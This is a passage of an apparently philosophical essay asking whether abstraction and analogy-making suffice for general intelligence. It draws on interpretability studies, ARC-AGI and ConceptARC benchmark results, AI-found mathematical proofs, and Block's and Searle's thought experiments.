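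Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied what the examples contribute. Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, completed 17 percent of the groups correctly after one example and 99 percent after ten. Wessel copied the activity of the relevant heads from runs with ten examples into runs with one, which raised the score from 17 to 88 percent. In runs with no examples, copying the activity of the heads for the last two stages raised the score from 1 to 56 percent. So the model already had the mechanism, and the examples mostly strengthened the signal going through it. Wessel found the same strengthening on simple letter puzzles but left open whether it happens with richer kinds of reasoning.

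A model can also represent a relation abstractly without using that representation to answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested four models on relations such as "opposite of", using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Some attention heads represented a relation in much the same way in all three formats. But what the heads with the most influence on the answers represented depended heavily on the format. In each model, the five most consistent heads included none of the five most influential.

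In one test, Opiełka and colleagues gave a model the word "salty" in a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations. They then added activity recorded while the model found opposites in multiple-choice questions. Activity from the heads that ignore format made "sweet" 35 percentage points more likely. Activity from the more influential heads mainly made an opening bracket more likely, by 53 points, apparently because brackets were part of the multiple-choice format. A similar dependence on format might explain why GPT-4 failed when the blank moved, but nobody has shown this.

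Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested language models on questions such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They kept only questions for which the model knew the facts on both sides, so a wrong answer had to come from a failure to draw the analogy. They could usually detect the relation "author of" in the network's middle and upper layers when a model answered correctly, but it was often missing when the model answered wrongly.

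Replacing the first pair with one that had worked in another question corrected up to 38 percent of the errors. In many of the remaining cases, the model had trouble applying the relation to the new item. Lee and colleagues copied the model's representation of "Jane Austen" to the word "as", which connects the two pairs, and this corrected up to 38 percent of the remaining errors. People tend to have more trouble noticing a relation, and usually find it easy to apply once they have noticed it. All of these studies examined the internals of fairly small or older models, so the mechanisms in GPT-5.4 may be different.

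### When stories look alike

Analogies are harder to find in stories because many of the details are irrelevant. In one problem Webb and colleagues used, a mule named Julius sees some pears that look rotten. He wants to check whether they are, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose between two stories about a girl named Cindy in a record store. In the first, she thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the second, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring anyway. Cindy can't afford the records in either story, but only the first story's events have the same causes as those in Julius's story.

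Lewis and Mitchell noticed that GPT-4's choices depended partly on the order of the stories. In the original data, it chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first, but in only 11 of 18 when it came second. The right story also often followed the source story sentence by sentence, so matching sentences could serve as a shortcut. When they reworded the right stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's performance seemed to fall more than people's did.

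According to *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026), models come close to human performance when analogous stories also resemble each other on the surface, but often fall below chance when they don't. In the hardest problems, a model must choose between an analogous story that looks different from the original and a similar-looking story that isn't analogous. Lee and colleagues found that when a model they studied chose the wrong story, its representations of the words in the original tended to line up with words in the story that merely looked similar.

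The strongest models handle such stories much better. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 20 stories by how closely each one paralleled a given story. The right choices illustrated the same proverb as the given story, and some of the wrong ones resembled that story on the surface. A score of 1 means that a model ranked every right choice above every wrong one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82, while two small Llama models scored about 0.35.

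### What this means for premise 3

Premise 3 now has strong support if analogy is read narrowly. GPT-5.4, a general language model not built for letter puzzles, can find a relation between strings in a scrambled alphabet and apply it to new letters almost without error. The studies of models' internals have found representations of relations that carry over to new words, which makes it less likely that models solve such problems only by recalling memorized answers.

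A high score doesn't show that a model makes analogies the way people do. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, stress that two systems can give the same outputs through completely different mechanisms. But premise 3 requires only that a computer have the ability, so a difference in mechanism matters only if having the ability requires doing it the way people do.

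A more serious gap is that letter puzzles don't test the richer ability to make analogies about anything. They supply the source of the analogy, so they don't show whether a model would think of a useful one on its own, and they don't test whether it would check its conclusion against the facts. GPT-3 could use a story about a general to solve a problem about a doctor, but it went back to its old answer once the story was no longer in its context.

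Long and colleagues warn that strong results on their puzzles "should not be interpreted as evidence of general reasoning ability", since they tested only one alphabet and six kinds of change. Inferring general intelligence from a score of 99 percent requires premise 2, which the score does not support. GPT-5.4 can do many things besides letter puzzles, but the puzzles can't show whether those abilities result from its ability to make analogies.

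## Abstraction puzzles and new mathematics as evidence

Letter puzzles all use an alphabet and a small set of changes, so a solver knows roughly what kind of rule to look for. Solvers don't have that help in Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, where each puzzle has its own rule that they have to work out from scratch.

### From grids to games

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format of the first two versions. A puzzle gives the solver a few pairs of colored grids, usually about three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce its partner. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible values for each cell. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, with numbers for colors and dots for empty cells:

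```
           Before       After

Pair 1     2 2 . .      3 3 . .
           2 2 . .      3 3 . .
           . . . 3      . . . .
           . . . .      . . . .

Pair 2     4 . . .      . . . .
           . . . .      . . . .
           . 1 1 1      . 4 4 4
           . . 1 .      . . 4 .

Test       . . . 5         ?
           . 6 . .
           . 6 . .
           . 6 6 .
```

The first pair fits several rules. Perhaps every 2 becomes a 3, or the upper shape takes the color of the lower one. The second pair rules out both, since it has no 2s and the lower shape takes the color of the upper one. In both pairs, the larger shape takes the color of the single cell, which then disappears. In the test, the 6s therefore become 5s and the 5 in the corner disappears. The solver has to match the 5 with the 3 and the 4 because each is the smaller of two shapes, even though they differ in color and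 position. This matching is an analogy on the narrow reading, and the rule is an abstraction.

The puzzles assume only what nearly everyone learns as a small child, such as counting and the idea that the world contains objects. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) stresses that they require no language or specialized knowledge. They are still not trivial for people. Two testers scored 97 and 98 percent on the hidden puzzles of the first version, but 1,729 online workers averaged 76 percent on one set of public puzzles and 64 percent on another, according to a study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

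ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. Its designers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. In the example above, a second rule might turn the larger shape upside down if the single cell was on the left.

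ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of permitted actions. The player must experiment to learn what moves, what blocks it and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a baseline from people who were new to the game. A score of 100 percent means the player matched or beat that baseline on every level.

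*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists four abilities that the games measure: exploring, modeling how the game works, setting goals, and making and carrying out plans. Only modeling is mainly abstraction. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence than a high score on the grid puzzles, but weaker evidence that abstraction alone produced the score.

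### ConceptARC and one concept at a time

A solver that gets a puzzle right once, when one shape has to take another's color, may still have no general grasp of "larger" and "smaller". In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell built ConceptARC to test for this general grasp of concepts. It has 16 groups of ten puzzles, and the puzzles in each group are variations on a single concept, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" or "same and different". Someone who understands "inside" should be able to use it whether the task is to erase, color or count what is inside a frame.

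People solved about 91 percent of the ConceptARC tests. The winning program from an earlier ARC competition solved about half, and GPT-4 solved about a fifth. People did well on every concept, while the program did much better on some than on others. The puzzles were designed to be easier than most of the original ARC puzzles, so difficulty can't explain the gap. ConceptARC therefore tests more directly than an overall ARC-AGI score whether a solver can apply the same abstraction to different cases. The overall score mixes many concepts and may hide the ones a solver lacks.

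### The record to December 2026

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as noting that scores on the first version took four years to rise from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with far more computing power.

Programs largely solved ARC-AGI-2 in less than two years. In the 2025 competition, where programs must run offline on limited hardware, the winner scored 24.03 percent on the hidden puzzles. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), and three other teams passed 85 percent.

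ARC-AGI-3 took about six months. When it came out, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent. These are some of the scores since then on games that the public can't see:

| When reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
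| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is abstraction in an unfamiliar setting, without instructions about what to look for.

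### How much of the score is memory

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model retains between steps and which tools it can use. In September, ARC Prize's standard harness let a model carry forward notes it selected. The provider's harness also preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the two harnesses differed by 37 points.

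OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the effect was discovered with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had a list of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and the harness dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarize old material instead of losing it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

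This comes close to a controlled test of premise 2, that the core of human thought is enough for general intelligence. Both conditions used the same model, so any skill it had at abstraction was the same too, but it could barely learn a game when it kept losing its recent reasoning. A defender of the premise can correctly say that memory is a resource, like paper for a mathematician, and that the new settings gave Sol no information about the games. But without that resource, its skill at abstraction was not enough even for a simple video game.

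Zeng and colleagues went beyond changing memory with a harness called Schema, which has a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored 98.98 percent. These figures are somewhat flattering, because the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, Schema left the models themselves unchanged and gave them a procedure for testing their ideas, which is the step after an analogy suggests one.

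The winners of the offline competitions relied on similar combinations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open language model, that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3, both on the public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs separately, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For the games, the agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder found no single component responsible for the result.

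Harnesses also make low scores hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that an ARC Prize study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 attributed their scores of under 1 percent to recurring reasoning mistakes. OpenAI later traced much of Sol's confusion to the harness, though Sol was a newer model. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, says that solving it wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI" while it remains unsolved. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong, because a very intelligent player would also do badly if something erased its thoughts after every move.

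### Small programs that solve the puzzles

If abstraction is enough for general intelligence, a program that can abstract a little should have at least a little general intelligence. This idea can be tested with several small programs that solve a fair number of ARC-AGI puzzles and do almost nothing else. For comparison, GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

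| Solver | What it is | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network with 76,000 parameters | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Network with 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's model | Small network trained for 67 cents | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Program with no neural network | | 13.33% |

CompressARC is the most striking of these. Chollet and colleagues explain that it starts from random numbers for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, so it uses no data from other puzzles and no text. It searches for the shortest description of the grids. In the example above, listing both "after" grids cell by cell takes 32 entries, while "give the larger shape the single cell's color and erase the single cell" takes one sentence. A short description has to leave out whatever the pairs don't share, so finding one is a way of forming an abstraction.

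AlexNot, by Case and Danger, also looks for short descriptions, but writes them as programs a person can read. It generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that describe the grids most briefly and accurately, and varies them to get the next batch. Hand-written pattern detectors guide which programs it tries. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds of ordinary computing and costs $0.000035. Case and Danger also built a version that recovers equations from measurements in physics and business, so the method can be used beyond grid puzzles, though they had to adapt it for each use.

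By December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, according to Faisal. A year earlier, Anthropic's best general model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6 percent. The two look about equally capable on this test, but Opus 4.5 could also write software, translate Portuguese and explain a tax form.

There are good grounds here for distinguishing a test score from the ability itself. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model failed more than nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so a solver trained on the latter can rely on a fixed set of concepts. Case and Danger add that the tests were meant to detect only the bare minimum of the ability to reason about something new, not general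 intelligence.

This reply defends premise 2 but weakens premise 3, that a computer could have the ability. If 45 percent doesn't show that a small network can abstract, 91 percent may not show that a larger system can. Large models may have seen too much of the test. ARC Prize (2025) found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colors that ARC-AGI uses, and nobody had told the model that it was taking that test. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data had included a lot of ARC-AGI material, but couldn't tell how much this had helped. The Decoder reported that many models do significantly worse on puzzles that aren't public.

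ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this objection because its scored games are hidden and differ from one another. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on it strongly supports premise 3. But the games also require exploring, planning and remembering, so the score can't support premise 2.

### High scores and paid work

The small solvers can do some abstraction and little else. Looking at general models that do extremely well on abstraction tests can also show how much that ability helps them in ordinary work.

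The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, yet it failed about four in five of the freelance projects.

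The failures may have little to do with intelligence, even though they look bad for the sufficiency claim. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupt files, missing parts, and drawings of a house that changed from one view to the next in the 2025 agents' work. An agent could make such mistakes because it can't check a video by watching it, or because it handles design software badly. Most people would fail this test too, and nobody doubts their general intelligence because of it. A good accountant, for example, can't produce an architect's drawings or an animated advertisement.

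The comparison with the accountant is the better of these two replies, but the accountant lacks training in architecture, whereas the models have read an enormous amount about it. They seem to lack the means to turn that knowledge into a finished job. If general intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, then it includes checking one's work and using tools, and anyone who attributes the failures to "other causes" concedes that abstraction is not enough. The failures matter much less if general intelligence is only the capacity to learn such things, as Chollet's definition suggests.

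These counterexamples may not last long, since the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. A model that passed every abstraction test and finished every project would not be a counterexample to the claim that abstraction and analogy-making are enough. It wouldn't confirm the claim either, because it would presumably also have much better memory, vision and tools.

### A proof with a new construction

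Somebody already knows the answers to the problems in these tests. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved. These proofs are closer to what people mean when they say an intelligent computer would find new relations between concepts.

One of the clearest cases is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and which OpenAI's AI proof settled in October 2026. The conjecture can be explained with a map of towns joined by roads, where each town must get one of a hundred colors. Every road has a rule that pairs each color at one end with exactly one color at the other. If a coloring can obey all the rules, it is easy to find. Once one town has a color, the rules determine the rest, so a computer needs at most a hundred attempts. This method fails when even the best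 coloring breaks a few rules. According to the conjecture, with enough colors it is NP-hard to distinguish maps on which a coloring can obey nearly all the rules from maps on which no coloring can obey more than a few. This means that an efficient method for telling them apart would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution.

To prove that a problem is hard, mathematicians usually show how to convert a problem they already know to be hard into the new one. A simple conversion involves a party at which some guests have quarreled. Finding the largest group with no quarrels inside it is equivalent to finding the smallest group whose departure would end all the quarrels, because the guests who remain after that departure are the largest peaceful group. If seven guests are present and the largest peaceful group has four people, three have to leave.

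Such a conversion resembles an analogy on the narrow reading. It maps the parts of one problem onto the parts of another while preserving certain relations, though the two problems may look nothing alike. Experts had looked for a suitable conversion for the Unique Games Conjecture for 24 years. Scott Aaronson reported in an October 2026 essay, *The Mathocalypse*, that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of that time, said the AI proof uses a completely new construction.

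This adds something to premise 3 that the puzzles can't, because nobody knew whether a suitable construction existed, whereas designers of letter puzzles and ARC-AGI grids make sure that a neat rule exists. The model also couldn't have memorized the answer, since no one had written it down. A skeptic may still say that it recombined methods from the literature, and it very likely did, but so do most human mathematicians.

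It adds much less support for premise 2. An analogy may suggest that a construction will work, but a proof must establish every step by deduction, and OpenAI released a version of this proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Whatever found the construction also needed a way to tell which of its ideas were wrong. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team credits the recent proofs to the same abilities as success on ARC-AGI-3, which the team lists as planning, memory, exploration and acquiring goals. Analogy isn't on the list, although it is hard to see how a system could find a new construction without something like it.

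GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far mathematical invention can be from general competence. OpenAI says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. According to the conjecture, any network that stays in one piece when any one line is cut has a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a set, because each edge borders two faces. The same model scored 7.8 percent on simple video games in the official harness. Even with OpenAI's memory settings, it scored below 48 percent on the public games, which is OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

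Chollet and colleagues offered an explanation for this unevenness in January 2026. They argued that AI could reliably automate a field if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and its answers could be checked automatically. Mathematics meets both conditions, while freelance design mostly fails the second because no program can determine whether a client will like an animation. If they are right, the recent successes depend heavily on checking, which is the part of analogical reasoning that is hardest to classify as analogy.

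### Why the makers want a fourth version

With ARC-AGI-2 largely solved, ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", the organizers' term for tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. ARC Prize had already explained in September that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence because, unlike most of life, its games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance.

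The foundation has long regarded invention as the main thing machines lack. An ARC Prize overview of the series says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", and in January 2026 Chollet and colleagues still placed machines that could efficiently produce paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The proofs of 2026 contradict the first statement, at least for discovery in mathematics. The second may still hold for now, since people had already stated all of these problems exactly. In 2002, for example, Khot saw that a question about coloring maps was worth asking because so many other problems depended on it.

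A test of invention will be difficult to design. Each puzzle in the earlier versions had one right answer or a goal that a program could recognize, but a new idea can't be checked against a known answer. The tasks also have to be easy for ordinary people, or else a machine that failed them might still be as intelligent as most of us. Few people ever invent a mathematical construction, but many can use a ball and two chairs to make up a game for a bored child, notice that it's too easy, and change the rules to make it fun.

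## Whether a machine must make analogies as people do

A machine might produce good analogies without being able to make them, just as a student can hand in correct algebra by copying a classmate's homework. The machine's scores would then be poor evidence for premise 3, that a computer could have the ability. Around 1980, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a machine that gives all the right answers. Block argued that his machine would lack intelligence, and Searle that his would lack understanding.

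### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against a definition of intelligence, inspired by the Turing test, as the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He starts with a version of Blockhead that only types. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour with one side always replying sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so many letters in an hour. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark from the judge, it keeps only the conversations that match the exchange so far and picks its reply from those in the same way.

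The argument has two premises:

1. The lookup machine would have the capacity to respond sensibly to anything a judge typed.
2. The lookup machine would not be intelligent.

So that capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block supports the second premise with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, but he is only repeating each one's moves against the other. Similarly, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But Block accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have ideas that never occurred to its programmers.

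A lookup machine for analogies could be much smaller. There are 26⁹, or about 5.4 trillion, letter puzzles made of three strings of three letters, like the one with abc, abd and ijk. At three letters each, the answers would fit on one large hard disk. A person who took ten seconds over each answer would need 1.7 million years to fill in the table. The finished table would give excellent answers without making any analogies, because a person would already have made one for every entry.

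The table stores "ijk becomes ijl" and "pqr becomes pqs" as separate, unconnected facts, so it contains no abstraction. Block says only that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and suggests that this may have to do with abstract principles. This supports the view that intelligence consists of abstraction and analogy-making, because a lack of abstraction explains what is wrong with the table. But the table also can't learn or check its answers, so the example can't show that abstraction is the only thing missing.

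One objection is that nobody could build the machine for conversation. Block answers, in a passage quoted in Podchaser's *The mind as computer*, that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. This is a good answer, but it also means the example tells us little about real machines such as language models, which are not just lookup tables.

Block also denies that a machine has to think like a person. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our movies, and that psychologists then find that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His argument rules out at least one way of producing answers as intelligent, but it doesn't settle how many other ways would qualify.

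### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer, as a person would, that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Searle imagines being locked in a room with a story and questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

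His argument comes to this:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow a program's rules by hand and give the same answers as the program.
2. That person would not understand the Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

So running a program is never enough for understanding.

To apply this to analogy, suppose the story in Chinese is the one about the general and the fortress, and the question is how the doctor should destroy the tumor. Searle follows the rules and gives the right answer without knowing that anyone asked about a tumor.

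Whether the room has made an analogy depends on what an analogy is. Searle's notes might record that the soldiers correspond to the rays and the fortress to the tumor, which counts as a mapping in Gentner's theory. If a mapping is enough, the room makes analogies. SME is in much the same position as Searle, since it matches ATTRACTS with ATTRACTS without knowing what attraction is. If making an analogy also requires knowing what the situations are about, Searle hasn't made one, which leaves open whether anything else in the room has.

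According to the "systems reply", the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorize everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

#### Hofstadter's reply to Searle

Hofstadter defended the systems reply in his "Reflections" on Searle's paper in *The Mind's I* (1981), an anthology he edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He objected that nobody could memorize such a program, which would fill millions or even billions of pages. He thought Searle's story was persuasive only because readers picture a few slips of paper and forget that nearly all the understanding would be in those pages.

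Hofstadter's better argument borrows a case from the philosopher John Haugeland. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals, so a tiny, very fast demon carries every signal for them. Searle agreed that she would still understand what she said, because her neurons would have the right causal powers and just need some help. Hofstadter points out that Searle was now listening to the woman and ignoring the demon, who might not understand her at all. Hofstadter then enlarges her brain to the size of the Earth and slows the demon down to human speed. The demon is now much like Searle in his room, doing errands that are meaningless individually but together produce the woman's thinking.

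This is a good reason to doubt premise 3, because it shows that a whole can understand something that the worker inside it doesn't. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett likewise described the systems reply as a distinction between levels. But the argument doesn't prove that the room understands Chinese. Searle can reply that the woman's neurons produce understanding and that paper can't, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

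Hofstadter objects to that answer because Searle gives no way to tell when understanding is present. He quotes Zenon Pylyshyn, who imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. On Searle's view, the person might keep talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it, which is uncomfortable to accept but not impossible.

Hofstadter's later complaint that ACME's symbols could stand for almost anything sounds surprisingly like Searle. But Hofstadter thought a program with a rich enough web of concepts would solve the problem, whereas Searle thought no program could.

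#### What each objection is about

Block's objection concerns intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. A better program could meet it, for example by working out answers from general principles. Searle's objection concerns understanding, and no improvement in a program could meet it. He applies it even to a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, because someone could carry out the same steps with water pipes and valves.

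Searle grants that the room could answer every question correctly. Someone who defines general intelligence as competence can therefore accept his whole argument and still believe that abstraction and analogy-making are enough for it. Block's argument is harder for them to dismiss, because anyone who infers an ability from a test score has to consider how the machine got the score.

### Puzzles solved by shortcuts

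AI models sometimes find a rule that fits the examples but isn't the intended one. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. The rule from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for each color, and removed the first two. It fit all the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the solver should pick the color in the middle of a row. The rule from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the least frequent numbers and picked the second smallest of them, which happened to be correct.

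Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied how common this is. They gave three models 480 ConceptARC tests and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. Then they judged whether each rule was the one the designers had intended, another rule that fits the examples, or a rule that doesn't fit them. The human data came from an earlier study. These are the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run code:

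| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Other rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct grids. So o3 did slightly better than people, but about 27 percent of its correct grids came with something other than the intended rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's.

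The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw colored pictures rather than numbers and had no reason to ask which color was larger. Many of the human rules were also too unclear to classify. A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, although the stated rules matched the grids in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 percent of cases.

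When the grids were given as pictures instead of numbers, the scores understated rather than overstated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid only 29.2 percent of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0 percent of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 percent. The models often stated the right rule but produced a grid of the wrong size.

Using a shortcut is different from looking up an answer. Gemini's sorting rule is an abstraction, since it keeps something that the examples share, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. But these rules can fail when the details change. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the color that filled the smallest share of the space it spanned. That works only when the bottom shape happens to be the sparsest, while a person who sees one shape lying under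 another can identify it either way.

#### Later results

Beger and colleagues later tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the ordinary ARC-AGI puzzles, replacing each digit with a symbol such as & or # but changing nothing else. In two runs on the first version of ARC-AGI, its score fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 percent in both runs to 17 and 13 percent. The model seems to have adapted to digits in training, so its ordinary scores overstate how well it would handle an unfamiliar format. Still, it solved most of the easier first-version puzzles in symbols.

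*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten tests, so a solver with a partly correct rule is likely to fail at least one test. The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one test right in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It got 83 percent of the tests right for "center" but only 36 percent for "same and different".

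The model got 63 percent of the tests right. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten tests in about 1 percent of the puzzles, so it had evidently learned some rules well and others only partly. More examples can help with the partly learned rules. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch completely solved 2 percent of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and 58 percent when given 24. But by Chollet's definition, needing eight times as many examples is a sign of less intelligence.

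Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Qwen3.5-27B represented puzzles as similar mainly when they required the same operation, such as recoloring or moving something, and less when they shared a concept such as "inside and outside". So the model forms abstractions, but they don't fully match those of the puzzles' designers. People might also group the puzzles by operation, and nobody has shown that the model uses these groupings to find its answers.

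Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and GPT-5.2 is much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. The studies show that a correct answer can come from a poor rule, but not how often this happens with the best models now.

### Hofstadter's judgments of language models

Hofstadter should know best what his theory implies about language models. His June 2022 essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, describes absurd questions that he and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3. GPT-3 answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time on October 13, 2017. Hofstadter concluded that the answers had no concepts behind them, only a huge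 amount of absorbed text. He called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, it had no idea that it was babbling.

Hofstadter's theory clearly suggested the questions. If thinking means stretching concepts to fit new cases, a good way to test whether a machine has concepts is to stretch them until they no longer apply. But the theory didn't predict that GPT-3 would fail, because it describes what thinking consists of, not what a network can learn from text. The failure was also weaker evidence than it looked, since a person who took the questions as a game might have invented a date too. Later that year, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had outscored students on letter puzzles modeled on Hofstadter's own, and someone who accepts his theory could treat either result as the important one.

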